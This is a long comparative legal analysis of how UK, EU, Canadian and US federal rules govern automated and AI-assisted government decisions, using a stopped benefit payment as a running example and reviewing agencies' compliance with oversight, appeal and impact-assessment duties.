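Article 22B mainly restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. Such a decision needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case it must also be necessary for a contract or be required or authorised by law. With other personal data, a public body no longer needs a specific exception to automate a decision, though it still needs a lawful ground for using the data. Decision-makers also may not base a solely automated decision on "recognised legitimate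 interests", the same Act's new ground for processing data.

Article 22C requires that people get information about a solely automated decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In the running example, a British agency could let software stop the payment based on ordinary income data, as long as the claimant could then get a person to intervene. The article does not require the agency to keep paying in the meantime. An agency deciding disability benefits would again face the stricter conditions for health data.

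This weakens the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, which Green criticised. A British agency can automate openly and assign its staff to disputed cases. However, ministers may no longer have to persuade Parliament before a benefits agency automates a decision, and claimants who never complain may never have their cases read by anyone.

Article 22D lets the government decide by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of cases. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations. A minister could use this power to require officers to open the underlying record, or to declare that a brief confirmation is enough. Ministers can also add to the safeguards or exclude measures they consider inadequate.

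Police and the intelligence services have separate rules, which Parliament amended in the same section.

| Who decides | When a decision counts as automated | What the person can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Most public bodies and companies | There is no meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| Police and other law enforcement bodies | There is no meaningful human involvement | The same, unless an exemption applies |
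| Intelligence services | Nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | An existing right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions, and a right to intervene |

The police can withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect national security or other people's rights. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. No one has to request this review, which helps people who would not have known to ask. But they may never learn about the decision or the review, in which case they can't supply facts that would show the decision was wrong.

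The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A decision falls outside the rule if an officer had an "opportunity" to reject the software's result, even if the officer clicked "confirm" without reading it. Under the test for police and other public bodies, the same click would hardly count as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, has to give practical advice on what "meaningful" means. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* reported that the regulator planned to publish updated guidance in spring 2026. It opened a consultation on the update on 31 March, almost two months after the law took effect. A guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: data protection and privacy changes*, listed the regulator's final updates as still to come. Agencies that automated early therefore had to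 interpret the new test without final guidance.

### The AI Act's rules for systems and their overseers

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems, unlike Article 22, apply even when an official makes the final decision. High-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The agency's statistical model of overpayments would very probably count as high-risk. Article 22 covers both that model and a fixed rule that cuts a payment when income exceeds a set limit, but the fixed rule probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

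Article 14 applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A screen that shows an overpayment score but gives the officer no way to reject it would not satisfy the article.

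Article 26 requires deployers, the bodies that use the system, such as a benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European guidelines on Article 22 are similar but don't mention support. An officer whose manager forbids refusals lacks authority, and one with two minutes per case and no access to payroll records arguably lacks support.

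A special rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, bars anyone from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. That might have helped in the Detroit case, where police arrested a man after a false match. However, EU or national law can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate. In these areas, someone can lose their freedom because of a false match. Two people can also make the same mistake, especially if both see the same ranked list of faces, so keeping the checks separate matters more than how many there are.

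Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the listed high-risk systems. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The claimant could use this right even if an officer had genuinely reviewed the flag, whereas the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

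Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for listed uses such as benefits, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in effect since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to help claimants much sooner. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

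### Can a law demand awareness of automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible but sets no limit on how much of the bias is acceptable. A provider might read this as a duty to notify and add a line to the manual saying that people tend to trust computers too much. Officers could then go on confirming every flag.

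The division of duties makes the problem worse because the Act mentions automation bias only in the duties of providers. Psychologists link automation bias to screen design, which the provider controls, but also to workload, training, tiredness and whether people have to answer for the outcome. The agency controls many of these other causes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that the agency also has to act on the causes it controls.

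It is also hard to prove that an officer deferred to the software. A single wrong decision rarely shows this, since people also make mistakes without software. An investigator would need many decisions and would have to know which ones were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The employer's reviewer may still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law does not use a fixed percentage to decide this. If nobody can say what the correct outcome was, it is hard to show that bias led the reviewer away from it.

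This difficulty is smaller for many benefits decisions, which depend on facts that someone can check. A regulator could sample confirmed flags, check the facts and count the errors the officers missed. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that experts could use the records required by the Act to check decision time stamps for signs of inattention. Fifty confirmations in ten minutes would be strong evidence against the agency, even if no one tested what the officers were thinking.

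Besides its clause on awareness, Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that providers must therefore take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that a loosely worded legal duty can become more specific as psychologists learn which measures work.

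There is also a case against outlawing the bias directly. Agencies under pressure to show that officers do not defer to the software might encourage them to reject correct results, harming claimants the software had treated properly. Duties about training, time and authority partly avoid this problem, and compliance with them is easier to inspect. However, they do not limit how many errors reviewers may miss. Until a standard or a court sets that limit, an agency with good paperwork and poor reviewers has a fair chance of passing an inspection.

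Laux and Ruschemeier argue that after SCHUFA, a decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if it depends decisively on the system's output, however well the agency has trained its officers. The benefits agency could therefore meet every duty in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still need a law that authorises it to stop the payment.

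## What does Canada's directive require at each impact level?

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department first works out how much harm a system could do, which places the system at one of four impact levels, from I to IV. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It is a binding policy of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how departments operate, not an act of Parliament.

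### Adding an officer does not remove the duties

The directive covers any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement in an administrative decision, meaning one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* classifies decision support as partial automation and confirms that it is covered even when an officer makes the final decision. The directive applies if software gives the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation at any point in the process. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that "assists or replaces" may also cover AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions.

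Unlike Article 22, the directive is not limited to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a department cannot avoid its requirements by having an officer click "confirm". The department must still assess the system, publish the assessment and test the data for bias. This removes one of the incentives for nominal review that Green criticised, but it does not make the officer's review more careful.

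In another respect, the directive is narrower than Article 22. The scope guide leaves out software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward criteria from a law, such as a minimum age of 18. The government reasons that no one exercises judgement when applying such a rule. But in the running example, a fixed rule that stops payment whenever recorded earnings pass a limit in the regulations could fall outside the directive even if no officer is involved, although Article 22 could apply to it.

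The directive would cover a model that scores claims for likely overpayment. It would also cover software that matches claimants to payroll records and shows the result to an officer, since the guide lists "fuzzy matching" among its examples. That helps the claimant whose payment stopped because of a mistaken match to someone else's payroll record, even though the arithmetic was correct.

### How a department calculates the impact level

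The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to manage it (mitigation). The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers add up to at most 77.

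The table gives the maximum for each area of risk, with invented scores for the benefits agency's overpayment model.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Overpayment model (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 28 |
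| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The model's 95 points are 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III (51% to 75%), so an officer must make the final decision. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II covers 26% to 50%, and Level IV covers 76% and above.

A high mitigation score can lower the level. If it reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 of the 77 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The model's 95 points become 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. The agency may then let the software stop payments by itself. With 61 mitigation points, it would have had to keep the officer. Any system with a raw score between roughly 86 and 99 can drop to Level II in the same way.

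The deduction has some merit because it gives departments a reason to build in audit trails, check their data and set up a proper appeals process. However, a human decision is itself a safeguard, and the formula lets a department replace it with others that may not catch the same mistakes. An audit trail would show afterwards which payroll record the system had used, but it would not stop the claimant from missing a rent payment. A department could also qualify for the deduction without earning any points for consultation, which accounts for only 10 of the 77.

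Taking the measures that the directive requires at a system's impact level does not lower that level. To lower it, the department would have to complete a new assessment with updated information.

Questions about data can add slightly more points to a system's score than questions about impact. A system that earned every point for impact and type of decision, but none elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, and sit at Level II. No real system would score this way, but the example shows that the level reflects more than how a wrong decision would affect someone.

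The instructions also tell departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard that may not exist. On risk questions, however, it can understate the risk, and a department that knows little about a vendor's algorithm could get a lower risk score than one that had looked into it.

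### What changes from one level to the next

The table sets out the main duties that vary by level in the April 2023 text of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Software may decide without direct human involvement | Same as Level I | Specific points for human intervention; a person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Expert review of the system | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
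| Advance notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

At Levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

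The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring among the changes, but does not mention the rule on human decisions. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for applying an American AI risk standard in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. Guidance on the assessment tool from May 2026 still says that human involvement increases with the impact level, so the basic division between levels probably remains.

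The details may well have changed. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a November consultation draft, kept the human final decision at Levels III and IV and added detail about the person's role. People would review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. At Levels I and II, they would take part in quality assurance and could also override the system. The section numbers in the 2026 guidance do not match this draft, so the adopted version is not identical to it.

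Under the 2023 text, an officer who spends two minutes on a review, sees only the flag and clicks "confirm" is still a human making the final decision. The rule does not cover access to the payroll record, the time available or whether the officer's manager allows refusals. The draft's duty to review for accuracy would be harder to satisfy that way. But the draft still does not require adequate time or a manageable workload, which an agency under pressure would sacrifice first.

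Under the draft, departments would also document complaints, unexpected impacts and overrides, and use these records to correct problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed this mainly to protect people with disabilities, but it would be useful more widely. A log of overrides alone gives only the override rate. By comparing the log with complaints it later upheld, a department could find wrong flags that officers had confirmed and begin to estimate how many errors officers were missing.

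Expert reviewers examine the system before it goes into use. They do not see individual claimants, but they might notice that a matching rule confuses people with common surnames. The department chooses the reviewers, so their independence depends heavily on it. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review, and leaves vetting to the department.

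### What departments have published

Since 2023, departments have had to publish the assessment before they launch a system, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The assessments on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* include those for tools that support decisions on disability benefits for veterans, tools that help process applications from privately sponsored refugees, and Remote Reporting, a border agency programme whose smartphone app uses facial recognition.

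One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave a score of 30, or Level I, to a machine-learning model that helps prioritise work on employment insurance claims. The model therefore needed no expert review, notice or direct human involvement in decisions. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* from PSPC, the federal public works department, placed a prototype AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at Level II. These results show only that the directive would have let the departments remove their staff from decisions, not that they did so.

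Level I seems low for a system that affects when unemployed people's claims get attention, but ordering a queue is easier to undo than refusing a claim. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so a score of 30 points from that version is hard to compare with the same score today.

A more basic problem is that departments assess themselves. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal register of AI systems, points out that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. A department that wants to automate quickly has good reason to prefer Level II to Level III. Its answers are published, so outsiders can challenge them, but only if they read them and know enough about the system to spot a doubtful one.

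### Visa triage: software approves and officers refuse

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications, and it divides the work between software and staff in a way that the impact levels do not. When an application looks straightforward, the software can approve the applicant's eligibility, and an officer then checks for grounds for refusal, such as a criminal record or a security risk. Applications that the software does not clear go to an officer for a full assessment, and only an officer can refuse an application.

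This directs human effort to the decisions where a mistake would hurt the applicant most. The directive itself applies the same rule whether or not a decision favours the applicant. At Level II, software could refuse applications as well as approve them, and at Level III, a person would have to make the final decision even if everyone agreed the application should succeed. Finland's law does treat favourable decisions differently, since it guarantees human review unless the software granted what the person asked for. A benefits agency could do the same by letting software restart payments but allowing only an officer to stop them.

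The arrangement can still produce biased results. If the model clears applicants from some countries less often, they face longer waits and closer scrutiny than others with equally good applications. Officers may also be more suspicious of a file if they know the model did not clear it. Because the software refuses nobody, counting automated refusals would not reveal either effect. The department would have to compare refusal rates and waiting times for similar applicants whom the model had sorted differently.

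### Who is outside the directive, and who enforces it

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because the agency's own statute excludes it. This is a large gap for benefits, since the agency pays the Canada Child Benefit as well as collecting taxes. If the agency ran the system in the running example, it would not have to follow the impact levels, though it could choose to. The armed forces are also exempt, but the defence department is not. The 2023 text also excluded independent officers of Parliament, such as the Auditor General, but the 2024 review proposed removing that exclusion.

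Systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Routine maintenance does not count, nor does retraining that leaves a model's analytical capabilities much the same. A fraud model from 2019 could therefore stay exempt as long as updates did not change what it does, but it would lose the exemption if the department extended it to a new group of claimants.

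National security systems are also outside the directive. The scope guide encourages departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as many requirements as they safely can, for example by testing for bias but withholding some details from the public. For other systems, a department can ask a central review board for an exception, explaining why it can't comply. The senior official responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer must both approve the request. The guide does not list which explanations are acceptable.

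Enforcement happens inside government. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance, and the 2023 text allows any measure available under the Financial Administration Act against a department that breaks the rules. The 2024 review proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview. This would give the Secretariat more information, although it would still rely largely on departments' own reports.

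The directive requires the department to explain a refusal and tell people how they can challenge it, but it creates no appeal of its own. Someone who thinks an officer merely approved the software's output would have to use whatever appeal the benefits law provides or ask the Federal Court to review the decision. The government can amend the directive without Parliament's approval.

### *Haghshenas*: did the officer still decide?

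The Federal Court considered that kind of complaint in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023 FC 464). An officer had refused a work permit to an Iranian applicant, who objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, a tool that gathers information from applications and displays it to officers in a spreadsheet. He argued that the decision came from artificial intelligence and could not be reasonable until the department explained how the software affected the outcome.

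The court rejected both arguments. It accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. It then applied the usual test in Canadian judicial review, whether the decision was fair and reasonable given the record. In the court's view, the use of artificial intelligence did not change that test, and the applicant lost.

In *Haghshenas*, the court was satisfied that an officer had made the decision and did not examine how much the officer had relied on Chinook. The Amsterdam court in the Uber case, by contrast, made the company prove that its employees were really involved in the decisions. The cases are not strictly comparable, because the Dutch judges were applying Article 22 of the GDPR and the Canadian judge had no equivalent statute. The department also says that Chinook organises information and does not score applicants,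 so the case is a weak test of whether officers defer to a recommendation.

The Canadian approach would still help some people. If the file showed that the payroll record carried another person's date of birth, a judge could find it unreasonable to stop the payment, whether the software or the officer made the original mistake. The claimant would not need to prove automation bias. Winning would be much harder if the file contained only the flag and a plausible reason for accepting it, because the judge would have the same limited record as the officer.

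## What do the US federal memoranda require, and have agencies complied?

Federal agencies get their AI rules mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and operations. In 2020 Congress told OMB to issue such rules but let it decide most of their content. The Biden administration issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024). About a year later the Trump administration replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), without needing a vote in Congress. Both memoranda require agencies to test their riskier systems, monitor them and keep people involved in decisions. They bind only the agencies, and each has a footnote stating that the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

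### What makes a system high-impact

M-24-10 had separate categories for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, which M-25-21 merged into high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as someone's civil rights, health or access to government services. Stopping a benefit clearly has such an effect, but it is much harder to say when an output is a principal basis for doing so, and neither memorandum defines the phrase.

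Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't escape the rules just by adding an officer, as it might under the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. But it can argue that the system's output wasn't a "principal basis" for the decision because the officer relied mainly on something else. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, criticised this test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis, and much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Canada's directive is close to her alternative because it applies to any technology that assists an official's judgement.

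Both memoranda list uses of AI that agencies must presume to be covered, including detecting fraud and deciding whether people remain eligible for benefits. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied if the agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under M-25-21, it applies to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. Read literally, the newer presumption helps only once the agency has conceded that its AI plays that role, which is the most disputed point.

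The presumption about listed uses is also easier to rebut under M-25-21. Under M-24-10, only the agency's chief AI officer could decide that a listed use was not rights-impacting, and only after a documented risk assessment. M-25-21 lets any "appropriate agency official" make that decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, although the chief AI officer can overrule it.

The memoranda do not cover some systems, whatever their effects. Neither memorandum treats software as AI if people wrote all the rules it follows, so a fixed rule that stops payment when earnings exceed a limit is exempt. Canada's directive covers more rule-based systems. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices, and AI that forms part of a national security system is exempt from the memoranda. The memoranda also don't cover state governments, including the Michigan agency whose MIDAS system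 wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud. M-24-10 expressly did not require federal agencies to make its safeguards a condition of federal funding.

### What changed between the two memoranda

The table compares the clauses that matter most to someone facing an automated decision.

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Agencies identify the decisions in which AI may not act without additional human oversight | Oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
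| Staff training | Must help staff combat automation bias, among other problems | Must help staff interpret the output and manage risks |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required if the use of AI led to the decision | Not among the minimum practices |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required "where practicable", except for systems used solely against fraud, cyberattacks or crime | Not among the minimum practices |
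| Human review and appeal | Required "where practicable"; if no appeal is possible, the agency must arrange another form of human oversight | Required "when appropriate" |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same grounds |
| Pilots | No general exemption for use in real conditions | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |

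The loss of notice probably matters most. M-24-10 cited the denial of benefits as an example of a decision that people must be told about, and the notice had to mention any right to appeal. A claimant today would normally still get a letter, because other laws require one, but the letter need not mention AI. Someone who doesn't know that software matched them to a payroll record is less likely to suspect that it matched the wrong person.

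The appeal requirements in M-25-21 and M-24-10 differ less than they seem to. M-25-21 requires "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and the agency judges when that is. M-24-10 was also hedged, with "where practicable" and "if appropriate" in the same sentence. Its main advantage was that it included a fallback for cases in which an appeal was impossible.

The word "suitable" in M-25-21's human oversight requirement sets no minimum for the reviewer's time, information or authority. European guidelines or the AI Act address each of these in some form. M-25-21 also requires a fail-safe that limits serious harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has always stopped payments first and checked afterwards could cite that practice as a reason to continue. M-24-10 didn't define adequate oversight either, though it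 required agencies to consider which decisions needed a person.

M-25-21 introduced an exemption for pilots. It lets agencies try systems on real people without the full safeguards, provided that the people can opt in and out "when possible" and that the agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable". It doesn't limit how many people a pilot can include or how many months it can last. The earlier memorandum, M-24-10, exempted AI that an agency was only evaluating before a purchase or testing under controlled conditions.

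### The stopped payment under M-25-21

Suppose the benefits agency in the running example is federal, and the officer sees only the overpayment model's flag before clicking "confirm". The flag is then a principal basis for stopping the payment, so the model is high-impact.

The agency must therefore have tested the model before using it and written an impact assessment, reviewed by someone who did not help develop the model. It must train the officer, monitor the model's performance and provide suitable oversight. Showing the officer the payroll record would be an obvious way to provide that oversight, but the memorandum doesn't require it. The claimant should also get a timely human review, since one seems clearly appropriate here. But the agency doesn't have to say that a model flagged the claim or keep paying during the review.

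M-24-10 would also have required the agency to notify the claimant. The claimant might not have been able to opt out, because the memorandum made an exception for systems used solely to detect fraud. That exception arguably would not cover a model that also detects honest mistakes.

If the officer reads the payroll record and phones the employer before stopping the payment, the agency can say that it based the decision on the employer's answer rather than the flag. If that is right, the minimum practices don't apply to the model. The agency could keep using a model whose flags are mostly wrong, without testing it, as long as its officers caught the mistakes. Claimants would still have to answer questions and wait. If the officers' workload then doubled and they began confirming flags without reviewing them, the model would become high-impact, but the agency might not notice because it had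 no duty to monitor the model.

### When careful review removes the safeguards

The government's personnel office, OPM, applied this reasoning to hiring in August 2026. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memorandum from its director, says that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. It adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a system, because the test is whether the official's own judgement actually justifies the decision.

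OPM describes real review in more detail than M-25-21 does. Software that screens résumés must identify the documents its output relies on, and the official must be able to open them. The agency must also check the software's accuracy on samples, especially for applicants the software would reject. The agency must treat the software as high-impact if officials in practice "ratify AI outputs" without looking at the underlying record, or if an official's recorded reason for a rejection merely restates the software's.

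This has the same weakness as the European test of meaningful human involvement, since the agency first decides whether its own review is real enough to lift the safeguards. OPM requires written documentation, which gives an auditor something to check. But an official who reads the software's summary before the résumé may sincerely believe that the decision was based on the résumé, even if the summary influenced it.

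In the OPM blog post *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, the agency's chief information officer argued that agencies had been too cautious about hiring tools. In his example, software that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé supports the decision without becoming its basis, because the official considers the whole application. That seems reasonable when the software highlights the right lines. But if it misses the one job that qualifies the applicant, a busy official may miss it too, which is an error of omission.

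FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. He thought the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions, but he worried that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to the minimum practices. OPM reminds agencies that they may use high-impact systems, though the label requires paperwork and testing.

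Kupor states that the guidance is not an official OMB determination and that M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. The guidance covers only hiring, but its reasoning would apply equally well to benefits, and other agencies had already used a version of that reasoning.

### What agencies did by the deadline

M-24-10 gave agencies until December 2024 to adopt its safeguards. M-25-21 reset the deadline to 3 April 2026, after which agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless they had a waiver. FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, contacted 28 agencies, compared their answers with their public inventories of AI systems, and found that compliance was mixed (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

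The Department of Labor said it had met every requirement and had paused or ended any use that fell short. It listed one high-impact system, which removes personal information from documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, and either retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage of development. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete.

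Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. These changes may well have been correct. A general office assistant doesn't usually determine anyone's rights, and an agency that labels too many systems high-impact spends effort on the wrong ones. But reclassifying a system also removes the agency's duty to produce the evidence that would show whether the new label is right.

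The State Department retired one high-impact system. Its other two met some of the requirements, but FedScoop found no information on an established appeal process for either. The department may have had a process it didn't record, but someone reading the inventory would not know where to appeal.

The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had published no update and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security and Justice use AI in policing and immigration, where a wrong decision can lead to someone's arrest. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that parts of the Justice Department had not completed their assessments but said they were in progress. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though all agencies had known about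 the deadline for a year.

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found only one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy had classed as not high-impact anyway. A waiver requires a written justification, a report to OMB and a new certification every year. Agencies have little reason to seek a waiver when deciding that a system is not high-impact is less work.

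### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in mid-July, more than three months late. The inventory listed more than 50 high-impact systems at various stages, and the department had generally filled in the fields on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

Some entries lost information, however. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence plate analysis tool back to "pilot", although the department said the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also removed the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". Pilots are exempt from the full safeguards only if they are small and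 short, and the inventory didn't show that this pilot met either condition.

The department also moved one system, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool, up to high-impact and published details of its safeguards. But it marked the appeal process as not applicable. An analyst interviewed by FedScoop objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

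ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE gave no reason. The deadline may have led it to drop a questionable system, but an outside researcher guessed that the score hadn't helped.

### What the government-wide figures show

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses of AI. FedScoop reports that high-impact uses made up 12% of them, compared with roughly 16% for rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses in 2024. The number of uses in these riskier categories grew from 340 to 445, by a rough calculation. Their share fell partly because NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, mostly by adding research projects. Without NASA, the high-impact share would be about 14%. The fall therefore doesn't show that agencies relabelled a quarter of their risky systems.

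Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they were not, about one for every four that kept the label. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many of these agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called that definition "extremely narrow". Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 110 decisions were right without seeing how staff use the AI's outputs.

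*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from OMB's file, counts the safeguards that agencies reported for the 445 high-impact uses. Only 16 uses had an established appeal process. Agencies described the process as in progress for 78 and not applicable for 34, and gave no answer for the other 317. These figures may overstate noncompliance, because many of the 445 were not yet in use, so the deadline did not apply to them. The count may also omit updates that agencies made in April, when Veterans Affairs, which accounts for 215 of the uses, filled in many blank fields. Even among the 128 uses with an answer, only one in eight had an appeal process in place.

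Agencies reported all these figures about their own systems. The figures can show that an appeal process formally exists, but not whether anyone used it or whether the person hearing the appeal ever disagreed with the software's output.

Since M-25-21, OMB has issued another AI memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on buying large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It applies alongside OMB's earlier AI memoranda, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. OPM was still treating M-25-21 as the governing text in late August 2026.

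### What a claimant can take to court

The memoranda give the public no rights, so a claimant can't sue simply because an agency missed the April deadline or failed to provide suitable oversight. The main alternative is to sue under the Constitution, which forbids federal and state governments from taking someone's property without due process of law. Courts treat a benefit that a person already receives under a statute as property for this purpose.

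The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs how much the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the current procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability payments without a prior hearing. The Court ruled against him because he could respond in writing before the payments stopped and have a full hearing later. It also noted that disability benefits did not depend on financial need and that the decisions rested largely on medical reports.

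Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required states to hold a hearing before cutting off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. The claimant in the running example needs the payment for rent and lost it because of an income limit, so *Goldberg* may be the closer precedent. If so, the Constitution could require a hearing before the agency stops the payment, even though M-25-21 does not.

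Under the *Mathews* test, courts consider the risk of error whether a person or software made the decision. A claimant who could prove that most of the model's flags were wrong would therefore have a much stronger case. The testing and monitoring that M-25-21 requires could supply that proof, but an agency that has classed its model as not high-impact may have no such records.

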